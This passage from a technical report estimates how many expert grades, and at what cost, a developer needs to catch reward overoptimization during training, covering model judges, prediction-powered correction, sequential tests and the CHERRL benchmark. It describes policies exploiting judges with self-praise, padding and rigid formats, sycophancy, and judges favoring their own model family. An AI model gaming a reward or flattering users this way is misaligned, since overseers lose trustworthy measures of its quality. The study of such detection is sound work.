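A widening gap between benchmark scores and maintainers' judgments would be more worrying than a large one. METR found signs that quality as judged by maintainers was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, but it considers this finding weaker than the rest. The study may also understate how well the agents would do in use. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, points out that the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, and that METR does not present the result as a hard ceiling on ability. The four reviewers, from three projects, are also a small sample of software maintainers.

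FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, grades whether a maintainer would merge a code change. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, tests and a language model with a rubric do the grading, and maintainers do not read the code. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

### How late the experts came, and who acted

In all three cases, the automatic scores did not measure the faults that experts found. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, LAB's criteria did not penalize invented clauses, and SWE-bench's tests did not assess whether code was maintainable. Using a more accurate judge with the same criteria would have left all three faults in place.

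None of the experts evaluated a model while it was being trained. OpenAI's testers saw a finished candidate shortly before its release. The maintainers reviewed work by models already on the market, and Harvey's lawyers influenced the scoring of LAB only after Artificial Analysis had published a first version. So no case has expert grades from throughout training to compare with the rewards, and none shows at which step a fault began. METR's comparison over time comes closest, but it covers different models rather than checkpoints of one model.

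The responses differed. Artificial Analysis changed its score. OpenAI overrode a warning before launch, then reversed course four days after the rollout began because of what it saw in real use. METR's reviewers had no say over any model. The organizations that acted mostly turned the experts' objections into more automatic checks, such as the hallucination rule or the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added to its launch process. OpenAI also now says it will block a launch over behavior problems based on people's qualitative doubts, even when user trials look good.

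## How many expert grades a check needs and what they cost

To get expert grades from two points in one training run, a developer needs two checkpoints, tasks kept out of training, a professional's deliverable for each task, and human graders. The number of grades needed depends mostly on how small a change the developer wants to detect.

### Two graders and one unit

At each checkpoint, the policy does the held-out tasks. An expert compares each output with the professional's deliverable, as in GDPval, and the training judge makes the same comparison. For now, we assume that neither calls a tie. A judge that normally scores single outputs against a rubric can score both documents, and the one with the higher score wins. The proxy score P is the policy's win rate according to the judge, and the gold measure Q is its win rate according to the experts. Both are win rates because the difference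 between a raw rubric score and a win rate would depend on how the two scales line up.

Suppose the judge and the expert disagree on 34 of 100 comparisons. In 22 of them only the judge prefers the policy's work, and in 12 only the expert does. The gap is (22 − 12)/100, or 10 points.

Each comparison contributes +1, −1 or 0 to that sum, so the average squared contribution is the disagreement rate D, here 0.34. The variance of a single contribution is D − G², where G is the gap, and the standard error of the gap from n comparisons is about

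√(D/n)

With 500 comparisons, the error comes to 2.6 points, a slight overestimate because the calculation leaves out G². The 0.34 used for D is only an illustration, taken from how often OpenAI's automated grader disagrees with GDPval's experts. A developer would estimate D for the training judge in a small pilot.

The widening is the difference between two gaps, each with its own error. If the two checkpoints have independent sets of comparisons, the variances add up, and the standard error of the widening is √(2D/n). A test at the usual 5% level raises the alarm when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, the true change has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.8 standard errors, and the number of expert grades per checkpoint follows:

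Δ = 2.8 × √(2D/n), so n = 15.7 × D/Δ²

For a 10-point widening with D = 0.34, n is about 533. A five-point widening takes four times as many, about 2,130.

The same reasoning applies to a fall in the experts' win rate alone. The variance of a single win-or-lose verdict is at most 0.25, so 0.25 replaces D.

| Change to find | Grades per checkpoint, widening of the gap | Grades per checkpoint, fall in experts' win rate |
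|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5,920 | 4,360 |
| 5 points | 2,130 | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 533 | 392 |
| 15 points | 237 | 174 |

Detecting a change of a given size takes more grades for the gap than for the gold score, because the gap includes the judge's noise as well as the expert's. But the gap usually changes more. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, it widened by 15 points while the gold score fell by about three. If those had been win rates, 237 expert grades per checkpoint would probably have been enough to detect the widening, but detecting the fall would have taken more than 4,000.

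A check with just enough grades to detect the gap between the model judge's scores and the experts' may therefore be too small to show whether quality is still rising, flat or slightly down, which is the more important question. With 533 grades per checkpoint, the experts' scores have to fall by almost nine points before the test is likely to detect a decline. The developer would learn only that the judge's scores exaggerate progress.

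A developer who only cares about widening can use a one-sided test, which cuts 533 to about 420. Testing at many checkpoints calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the number. Ties lower it if the measure is the average verdict, because a tie counts as 0.5 and adds less variance than a win or a loss. With 21% ties, the share for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and equal wins and losses, detecting a five-point change takes about 1,240 grades instead of 1,570. Expert errors raise the number. Graders who agree 71% of the time record only about two thirds of a true change if their errors are independent, so detecting a true fall of five points takes about 3,800 grades per checkpoint, 2.4 times the number in the table.

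### Repeated tasks and repeated grades

Using the same tasks at both checkpoints reduces the number of grades needed. Some tasks are hard for the policy throughout training, and on some the judge always overrates its work. With shared tasks, these effects appear in the judge–expert gap at both checkpoints and partly cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. If the judge–expert differences on a task have correlation r between the checkpoints, the number of grades needed is multiplied by 1 − r, so at r = 0.5 the 533 grades become about 267. The developer has to estimate r from a pilot, and r will fall if training changes the policy's work a lot between the checkpoints.

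Repeated grades of one task add less information than the same number of grades spread over different tasks. GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model cover only 220 tasks, with nine grades each. If the policy writes bad care plans for heart failure, all nine nurses will tend to mark it down, so the ninth grade adds little to the first eight, and it provides no evidence about how the policy handles a lease or a budget.

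A rough calculation shows the size of the loss. When wins and losses are about equally common, two experts who agree 71% of the time on an output have verdicts with a correlation of about 0.42 (twice the agreement rate minus one). Verdicts on different outputs for the same task should be less alike, say 0.2, which is a guess. Each grade then overlaps with two others on the same output and six on the other outputs, and the 1,980 grades are worth

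1,980 / (1 + 2 × 0.42 + 6 × 0.2) ≈ 650

grades of separate tasks. If different outputs for one task had nothing in common, the figure would be about 1,080, and if they were as alike as two grades of one output, it would be about 450.

The following table combines the two effects. It uses the same guess of 0.2 and the assumption that this comes entirely from the difficulty of the task, which stays the same during training.

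| How the developer uses 1,980 expert grades at each checkpoint | Smallest fall in win rate found 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1,980 separate tasks, new ones at each checkpoint | 4.4 points |
| 220 tasks, three outputs, three graders each, new tasks at each checkpoint | 7.7 points |
| The same plan with the same 220 tasks at both checkpoints | 4.9 points |
| The same 220 tasks at both checkpoints, nine outputs, one grader each | 4.0 points |

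Training helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so the difficulty won't cancel completely, and the true figure for GDPval's plan lies between 4.9 and 7.7 points. The last row does best because an extra output costs almost nothing and an extra grade costs a lot, so each grade should go to a new output. With only one grade per output, however, the developer can't learn how often experts agree, so a small share of outputs should still have two graders.

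Leaving out the professional's deliverable and having experts compare the later checkpoint's outputs directly with the earlier one's saves more. If a policy's win rate against the professional falls from 50% to 45%, the standard model for ratings from paired comparisons (Bradley–Terry) implies that the later checkpoint also wins 45% of direct comparisons with the earlier one. Detecting that takes about 780 comparisons in total, while the two-sided design against the professional takes 1,570 at each checkpoint, or about 3,140. The direct design no longer shows how close the policy is to professional work, and each new pair of checkpoints needs its own comparisons. It also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that a policy that does better against the professional also does better against its earlier self. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a developer who mainly wants to know whether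 the last stretch of training helped.

### What 1,980 comparisons cost

Grading a comparison in GDPval takes 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 based on median wages for each occupation. At that rate, the 1,980 comparisons for one model cost about $170,000 and take about 3,600 hours, or a 40-hour week for 90 people.

| Check, all tasks new at each checkpoint | Expert grades at both checkpoints | Cost at $86 each |
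|---|---|---|
| 10-point widening of the gap | 1,066 | $92,000 |
| 5-point widening of the gap | 4,264 | $367,000 |
| 5-point fall in the experts' win rate | 3,136 | $270,000 |
| GDPval's full plan at both checkpoints | 3,960 | $341,000 |

The estimate of $86 per comparison is probably too low for the people GDPval recruits. It works out to about $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages likely understate the market rate for such experienced professionals. At an assumed $150 an hour, one comparison would cost about $270 and a full set of 1,980 would cost $540,000. The estimate also leaves out the cost of recruiting, interviewing and training the graders and of creating the tasks. Writing the deliverables alone for 220 new tasks would cost about $79,000 at the same median wages, before any reviews. That cost occurs once if the tasks can be reused.

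But 109 minutes is how long an expert took when she first saw a question. An expert grading a second output for the same task has already read the request, the files and the professional's version. GDPval's graders could also rank more than two deliverables in one sitting, so a single reading of the files can yield several comparisons. The paper gives the average time per comparison as "over an hour". At one hour each, the lower limit of that average, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $94,000.

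An expert grade costs more than 100 times as much as the output it evaluates when GPT-5 does the work. GPT-5 wrote a deliverable for about 76 cents, based on the cost ratio that Patwardhan and colleagues list. One expert comparison also costs as much as running the model judge for about 360 training steps in *Autorubric*'s small demonstration, though the outputs there were much shorter than a GDPval deliverable.

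### Model judges in place of experts

A second model judge, kept out of training, could replace the experts at a much lower price if it were accurate enough. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, built from GPT-5, agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time. That is five points below the experts' agreement with each other, a meaningful gap because a coin flip would agree about 50% of the time when wins and losses are balanced. Under the simple model that put the experts' accuracy at 82%, the grader is right in about 74% of comparisons.

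The grader agreed with experts less often than average on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the known tendency of models to favor their own family's output. The 65.7% excludes 12 of the 220 public tasks, ones the grader often could not handle. It had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts, and struggled with sounds other than speech. OpenAI released it because human grading is expensive, but doesn't consider it a full substitute for the experts.

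*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model on a different kind of comparison. GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and it was right 68.3% of the time. Noise in human preferences probably explains part of that low figure, because a judge can't reliably predict a choice that another person would have made differently.

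Model judges look better on narrower questions. On PRBench, the judge decides only whether an answer meets each of 10 to 30 criteria. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports that the judge, o4-mini, agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, compared with 79.6% between two experts. In the test, described in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), two experts and several candidate judges marked every criterion for answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.603 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.589 between the experts themselves. On macro-F1, which gives "met" and "unmet" equal weight, the experts were slightly ahead, with 0.813 to 0.801. GPT-4.1 did as well as o4-mini, and the team picked o4-mini because it was cheaper.

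On PRBench, a model can apply an expert's criteria about as consistently as another expert can, which is useful for estimating R, the score a faultless judge would give with the same rubric. A consistent judge can still be biased, though. If o4-mini made random errors on a fifth of 16 criteria, an answer's unweighted score would typically be off by about 11 points, and the errors would average out over a few hundred answers. If the errors were mostly lenient, like those of GPT-4o-mini in the science runs above, averaging over more answers would not remove them. Akyürek and colleagues also tested the judge only on answers from finished models, so the agreement rate may not hold for a policy trained against that judge.

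Artificial Analysis also replaces the experts on whole deliverables. Its version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA v2.1, gives each model one attempt at the 220 public tasks and compares the models' deliverables in pairs. The judge for each comparison is drawn from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, except that Gemini judges all comparisons with audio or video. The judge receives the files as extracted text and images, under the neutral names A and B. The pairings start out balanced and then concentrate on models with similar ratings, where a verdict is most informative. A Bradley–Terry fit converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

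In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had these models at the top:

| Model | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | ±23 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of direct comparisons, so the top three are effectively tied. A margin of error of 26 points corresponds to less than four percentage points in win rate. An expert check would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to reach about the same precision. However, the interval only accounts for chance in which comparisons the panel made. It doesn't widen if all three judges share a bias, such as liking a certain layout more than accountants do. Using several judges only averages out quirks that one of them has. Because the comparisons include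 no professional's work, the ratings show which model the panel prefers but not how any model compares with a person.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few expert grades

Instead of paying experts for every grade, an evaluation can combine a smaller number of expert grades with a model judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) first shows that raw judge scores aren't safe to use alone, even when they agree closely with human grades. In simulations with biased judges, tests on raw scores often found a difference between two systems where none existed. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, these false alarms were most frequent when agreement with humans was almost perfect. This makes sense because a judge with little random error gives very precise estimates, so a test can mistake even a small bias for a real difference.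 With yes-or-no verdicts, the false alarm rate did fall as agreement (κ) rose, but at κ = 0.81 a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time still raised them about 37% of the time.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations, on constructed data, resembles a comparison of two checkpoints. A developer rewrites a system's instructions to make its feedback plainer and shorter. The judge model favors long answers, and over 60 sessions it scores the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. A person then grades 15 randomly chosen items from each version. These grades agree closely with the judge's, but using them to correct the judge's scores puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, close to the 1.5 points built into the data. The judge's bias differed between the two versions because their answers differed in length. If a training run makes answers longer, the same bias would inflate the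 later checkpoint's score.

The correction in that example is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge grades a large pool of N outputs, experts grade a random sample of n outputs from the same source, and the judge grades those too. Write Y for an expert's verdict and f for the judge's. The basic estimate of the experts' win rate is

average f over the pool + average of (Y − f) over the expert sample

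Suppose the judge gives the policy a win rate of 62% on 5,000 outputs. On another 500, graded by both the judge and the experts, the win rate is 61% from the judge and 50% from the experts. The judge's figure is 11 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 11 = 51%. The correction term, −11 points, is the proxy–gold gap with its sign reversed.

With a weak judge, this basic version is worse than ignoring the judge. Its error depends mainly on D, and at D = 0.34 the standard error in the example is about 2.7 points, against 2.2 for the 500 expert grades alone. In yes-or-no comparisons with balanced wins and losses, the judge has to agree with the experts more than 75% of the time before the basic version pays off. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a weight λ that sets how much the judge counts:

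estimate = Ȳ + λ × (f̄ over the pool − f̄ over the expert sample)

where a bar means an average and Ȳ comes from the experts. At λ = 0 the judge drops out, and at λ = 1 this is the basic version. The best weight depends on how well the judge predicts the experts, and the method estimates it from the data. In the example it is about 0.29, so the estimate is 50 + 0.29 × (62 − 61) = 50.3%, with a standard error of about 2.1 points.

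The gain over expert grades alone is easy to calculate. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance with the best weight as

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

where σ² is the variance of the experts' verdicts and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and theirs. When the pool is much larger than the expert sample, the last fraction is close to 1, and the variance is about (1 − ρ²) of what the experts alone would give. The number of expert grades needed shrinks in the same proportion.

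For balanced yes-or-no verdicts, ρ follows from the agreement rate A. If both graders pick the policy half the time, they both pick it in A/2 of the comparisons. The covariance is then A/2 − 1/4, and dividing by the variance of 1/4 gives ρ = 2A − 1. Applied to the 1,570 grades for a five-point fall in the win rate:

| Judge's agreement with experts | ρ | Expert grades saved | Grades still needed per checkpoint | Saving at $86 each |
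|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 10% | 1,410 | $14,000 |
| 71% | 0.42 | 18% | 1,290 | $24,000 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 36% | 1,000 | $49,000 |
| 92% | 0.84 | 71% | 460 | $95,000 |

GDPval's automated grader is in the top row. A judge as good as PRBench's would be in the third row if it reached 80% on whole deliverables, not just on single criteria. The bottom row shows how often the strong judge of Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with a panel of other models. That judge scored about 80 against human experts.

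Noise in the expert grades also limits the saving. Under the simple model, even a judge that always picked the better document would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time, because the expert is wrong in the other 18%. Such a judge would save about 42% of the grades. Reaching 92% agreement would require tasks on which two experts agree about 85% of the time, or a judge that also predicts the experts' shared mistakes.

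Arawjo recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using one below 0.2. At 0.4, the expert sample gives estimates as precise as those from a sample about 1.5 times as large. For balanced verdicts, these limits correspond to agreement rates of about 82% and 72%. GDPval's automated grader is well below the lower limit. A second human expert is also below it, which suggests that the low agreement reflects the difficulty of the comparisons as much as the quality of the judge.

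PPI still helps measure the gap, even with a weak judge. In the original design, the training judge grades only the few outputs the experts see, which adds noise to P. But the judge can grade thousands of outputs at little cost, which nearly eliminates that noise. With only the error in Q left, detecting a 10-point widening takes about 390 expert grades per checkpoint instead of 533, or about 350 with the weighted correction at 66% agreement. Most of the saving comes from having the judge grade more outputs, and the rest from its skill at predicting experts. The saving assumes that the pool contains enough different tasks, since thousands of outputs for the same 20 tasks would mostly repeat the same information.

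When both checkpoints use the same tasks, the saving depends on a different correlation. Chen and colleagues show that the judge then has to predict how the expert's verdict changes from one checkpoint to the next, and a judge that can tell good work from bad may still do this poorly. Suppose a policy learns to add summary tables to its legal memos. The judge's verdicts change wherever a table appears, the lawyers' verdicts don't, and the two sets of changes are almost uncorrelated. The method then gives the judge almost no weight, so the developer has to pay for the full number of expert grades just when the policy has started to exploit the judge.

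According to Arawjo, the method requires experts to grade a random sample of outputs, so a developer can't send them only the ones that look suspicious. Anyone who adjusts the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with the experts has to collect new grades, because the judge will look more accurate on the old ones than it is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier preferences decide which pairs of models people compare next. Most earlier applications to AI evaluation assumed a sampling plan fixed in advance.

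Arawjo also asks for at least 30 expert grades per condition. This minimum is meant to make the intervals trustworthy, but they may still be very wide. With 30 grades at each of two checkpoints and a weak judge, the smallest detectable change in the win rate is around 35 points.

The correction only holds for the policy it was measured on. The formulas assume that the expert-graded outputs and the pool come from the same distribution, and training changes that distribution at every step. Suppose the developer measures the 11-point correction at step 100 and reuses it at step 300, when the judge's score for the policy is 75%. The corrected score is then 64%, an apparent gain of 13 points since step 100. If new expert grades had put the true figure at 48%, the policy would actually have lost three points. Reusing the correction assumes that the gap between the judge's scores and the experts'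 has stayed the same, which is the assumption the check is meant to test.

The weight λ needs less care. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate stays unbiased with any weight set independently of the expert grades. A developer can therefore reuse the weight from an earlier checkpoint, although each check still needs new expert grades. An outdated weight only makes the estimate less precise.

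## How often to check during training and between releases

Expert checks are so expensive that a developer may want to run only one, on the last checkpoint. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge, a single late check would have looked encouraging, because the last HealthBench score was well above the first. Only a check in the middle of the run could have shown that the score was even higher at step 200.

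### Three schedules for one run

An invented run of 600 steps shows what the choice of schedule can do. The policy starts with a 30% win rate against professionals, and its win rate then follows the reinforcement-learning curve of Gao and colleagues:

win rate = 30 + 10 × d(1 − 0.5 log d)

Here d is again the distance from the starting policy. In this run the policy moves slowly to d = 1.5 at step 300. It then starts exploiting a shortcut and reaches d = 5.4 by step 450, before slowing again and ending at d = 6. The win rate peaks at 43.6% around step 347.

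| Schedule | Steps checked | Win rates found | Best checkpoint found | Points below the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End only | 600 | 36.2% | Step 600 | about 7 |
| Every 150 steps | 150, 300, 450, 600 | 38.6%, 42.0%, 38.5%, 36.2% | Step 300 | 1.6 |
| Every 1.5 units of distance | 300, 358, 415, 600 | 42.0%, 43.5%, 41.2%, 36.2% | Step 358 | 0.1 |

The developer who checks only at the end sees a six-point gain over the start and ships a model seven points worse than a checkpoint it had already saved. Evenly spaced checks recover most of that loss. Spacing checks by distance does slightly better because it puts two of them in the 150 steps when the policy changed most, which also narrows down when the decline began. Computing the distance requires only the policy's own probabilities and no grader.

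Checking somewhere near the peak matters more than finding the exact step, because the curve is flat there. In this run the win rate stays within a point of its maximum from d = 1.75 to about d = 3.8. *Critical-State RL* (2026) has a toy example with the same property. The true score peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the score used in training keeps rising. A stopping rule based on a noisy version of the true score stopped at step 9 on average, and one based on the training score stopped at step 19. Stopping later lowered reward by 0.013, about a ninth of the loss from running to the end. The paper assumes the penalty in this example, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't evidence about real runs.

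A developer can adjust the grading schedule as results come in. If the run saves a checkpoint every 25 steps, experts can grade a few first, and the developer can then pick another between the two whose results differ most.

### Splitting a fixed budget

With a fixed number of grades, each additional check makes the others less precise. Suppose the developer can afford 3,000 expert grades, about $258,000 at $86 each. The starting policy counts as one of the checkpoints.

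| Checkpoints graded | Grades for each | Smallest difference in win rate found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 600 | 8.1 points |
| 11 | 273 | 12.0 points |

Both four-check schedules above need the third row. With 600 grades per checkpoint, a test would detect the fall from 43.5% to 36.2% only about 70% of the time. Fitting one smooth curve through all five results would help, but only if the real curve has the assumed shape. Three to five checkpoints seem like a reasonable compromise for most runs, since two are too few to show a peak, and with eleven only a collapse would be detectable.

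In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the value of frequent checks on a simulated computing platform shared by many customers. Their rule stops a training run after two successive declines in a benchmark score and keeps the best checkpoint. In the simulated runs that overoptimized, the score peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. Checking after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, and checking after every 15% saved 10%. Checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the run was nearly over before two declines could occur.

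An automatic benchmark stays equally precise no matter how often it runs, but expert grades get noisier as the developer spreads them over more checks. The team tested the rule at different noise levels, which helps estimate how well it would work with expert grades. A win rate from 100 expert grades has an error of about 0.05. At that noise level, the rule caught 89% of the overoptimized runs and wrongly stopped 7% of the healthy ones. At 0.12, the error from about 17 grades, it caught 70% and wrongly stopped 14%.

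These results are too optimistic for an expert check. The simulated declines were large, while the gold score in the medical run by Yang and colleagues fell only about three points. The simulated healthy runs also kept improving to the end, whereas real runs often level off. On a flat curve, three noisy scores fall in descending order by chance one time in six, and five checks include two declines in a row 42% of the time. A developer who stopped on that signal would abandon many runs that were doing no harm.

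### False alarms from repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Suppose experts compare the checkpoints from steps 300 and 600 directly, their verdicts arrive in five batches, and after each batch the developer tests all the verdicts received so far. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 14%. If the five tests instead used separate grades, for instance from five different points in the run, the chance would be 23%.

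A false alarm may lead the developer to discard a good checkpoint or halt a useful run, and after a few false alarms a team will start to ignore them. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, notes that performance in reinforcement learning can oscillate as the policy evolves, so even a real dip may not last.

Group-sequential tests, which medical trials use for the same problem, set a stricter threshold at each look so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. The Pocock rule uses the same threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts very strict and relaxes, with a threshold of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k of five. The result to compare with the threshold is z, the distance from an even split in standard errors:

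z = (wins − n/2) / (√n / 2)

The developer plans 800 comparisons in five batches of 160, each on a separate task and without ties. The wins in this example belong to the later checkpoint:

| Look | Comparisons so far | Wins so far | z | Uncorrected threshold | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 66 | −2.21 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 320 | 142 | −2.01 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
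| 3 | 480 | 209 | −2.83 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 640 | – | – | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 800 | – | – | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Without a correction, the developer would have declared a decline after the first batch. Under either corrected rule, the developer declares it at the third look, when the later checkpoint has won 43.5% of 480 comparisons. The developer can then cancel the last 320, which saves about $27,500. To keep an 80% chance of finding a real decline, O'Brien–Fleming needs about 3% more planned grades than a single test at the end, and Pocock needs about 23% more. O'Brien–Fleming suits expert grades better, unless the developer expects a collapse and wants to catch it in the first batch.

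Both rules require the developer to fix the number of looks beforehand. An always-valid test, which works like a bet, does not. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 whenever the earlier checkpoint wins a comparison and by 0.9 whenever the later one does. If the two are equally good, the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. In the example, the stake is 7.4 after 160 comparisons, 7.4 after 320 and 45 after 480, so this test also raises the alarm by the third batch. The multipliers work best when the later checkpoint wins 45% of the time. If it really wins 48%, the stake tends to shrink and the test will usually miss the decline.

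Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts detect a drop at an unknown time in a score that arrives at regular intervals. At each check, the chart adds to a running sum the amount by which the score falls short of its expected level, minus a small allowance, and resets the sum to zero if it turns negative. With an allowance of half a standard error and an alarm at four standard errors, it gives a false alarm about once in 340 checks and takes about eight checks to detect a drop of one standard error. Eight expert checks after the peak would be far too many. For a model judge that grades every 20 steps, eight checks take 160 steps, which is tolerable in a long training run. Zhang and colleagues considered CUSUM but preferred their rule of two declines because platform operators can easily understand it.

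Choosing the best of several checkpoints causes a related error. If five checkpoints are equally good and each has 600 grades, the highest win rate will be about 2.4 points too high on average, by chance. The developer should therefore have experts grade the chosen checkpoint on new tasks before quoting its score.

### The self-internalization gap

Cheap signals can watch the whole run and help decide which checkpoints the experts should see. A stronger model judge is one such signal, and Yang and colleagues ran theirs every 20 steps. The self-internalization gap of Mahmoud and colleagues measures, without any judge, how much the policy would change its answers if someone showed it the rubric. At each checkpoint the calculation goes as follows:

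1. Put the rubric into the policy's standing instructions, tell it to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and have it write ten outputs for each of 300 prompts.
2. For each output, compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the text while it can see the rubric.
3. Compute the same average for the same text with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3 and average over all 3,000 outputs.

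Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. The gap is −0.4, so without the rubric the policy makes each token, on average, about 67% as probable as with it. If the gap later shrinks to −0.2, the figure rises to 82%, and the policy writes more as it would if it had seen the criteria. If the gap widens again, training is no longer teaching the policy to meet the criteria unprompted, and the developer should consider stopping.

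The method assumes that the policy writes good answers throughout training when it sees the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in the two runs with the weak judge. On medical prompts, the panel scored the outputs written with the rubric between 75 and 83 out of 100 at every checkpoint, at least 45 points above the policy's ordinary outputs, so the target was good and stable. Growing answer length doesn't explain the signal, because answers grew most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing, and less under the strong one, where it kept closing.

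In the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the two peaked at the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score. A developer who picked the checkpoint by the gap would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for one who relied on the training judge.

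The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since two curves that both rise for the first half of a run will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times. The timing of the peak is better evidence, but 100 steps is more than a fifth of these runs. That is accurate enough to choose which part of a run the experts should grade, but not to choose the final checkpoint.

The larger weakness is that the gap takes the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect rubric omission. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts. A nurse reading both versions of a care plan might have objected early in that run, but the policy's probabilities would have given no one a reason to ask her.

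### Dating the onset of exploitation with CHERRL

Training logs may also reveal a habit such as self-praise long before the average score looks suspicious. To test whether a program can find such habits, researchers need runs in which they know when the exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), published in June 2026, to produce such runs. A clean judge scores each output against the rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one planted feature. The features were particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid format. The policy trains on the sum, and the team records the clean score separately.

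They date the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the gap between the sum and the clean score has passed a threshold and the planted feature appears in a sizeable share of the highest-scoring outputs. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most common date, using the earliest and latest dates as a range.

Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. It came earlier for features that already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, since training rewarded them along with the good work. Once it began, it could spread very quickly. In the medical run with planted words, the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. Checks every 100 steps could therefore find no exploitation at one check and find it saturated at the next.

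The team then had an AI agent, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, read the logs. It saw the prompts, the outputs, the rubrics and the total score, but not the clean score or the planted feature. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred, and narrowed down the step at which it began to spread. The better of two versions gave these dates:

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent's date |
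|---|---|---|
| Medical, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instruction following, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instruction following, rigid format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instruction following, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Four of the six dates fall inside the range, and the other two are five or six steps early. The only large error, 82 steps, is for the rigid format, which spread so gradually that its start date depends partly on how the start is defined. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also found all six cases but dated them less accurately. A simpler monitor that looked at each step in isolation missed three. The agent cost about five cents per run, less than the cost of four seconds of an expert's time at GDPval's rates.

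All six test runs contained exploitation, and the evaluation left out the two CHERRL runs that didn't, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent also read each log after the run had ended, when it could compare early outputs with fully developed habits. A developer needs to catch the habit while it is still rare, which is harder. Each run had only one planted feature, and every feature left a visible pattern in the text. If a policy learns to state the wrong dose confidently, there is no recurring phrase to count, and only someone who checks the dose against the chart will find the error.

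Each method may catch some faults that the other misses. The agent could notice padding that the rubric rewards, which the self-internalization gap cannot detect, and the gap may respond to a broad loss of skill that leaves no recurring phrase in the outputs. But both can miss the same faults, and a developer who calls the experts only when a signal fires will never learn about them. The developer should therefore run at least one expert check in the second half of the run, regardless of the signals.

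### Grading time, training time and release dates

Wang and colleagues call dense human feedback over a whole training run infeasible, and the timings support this. The main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues each took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or roughly 13 steps an hour. If an expert needs 109 minutes for one comparison, training advances about 24 steps in that time. Detecting a ten-point fall takes 392 grades per checkpoint, about a week's work for 18 people, so the run would end long before the grading did.

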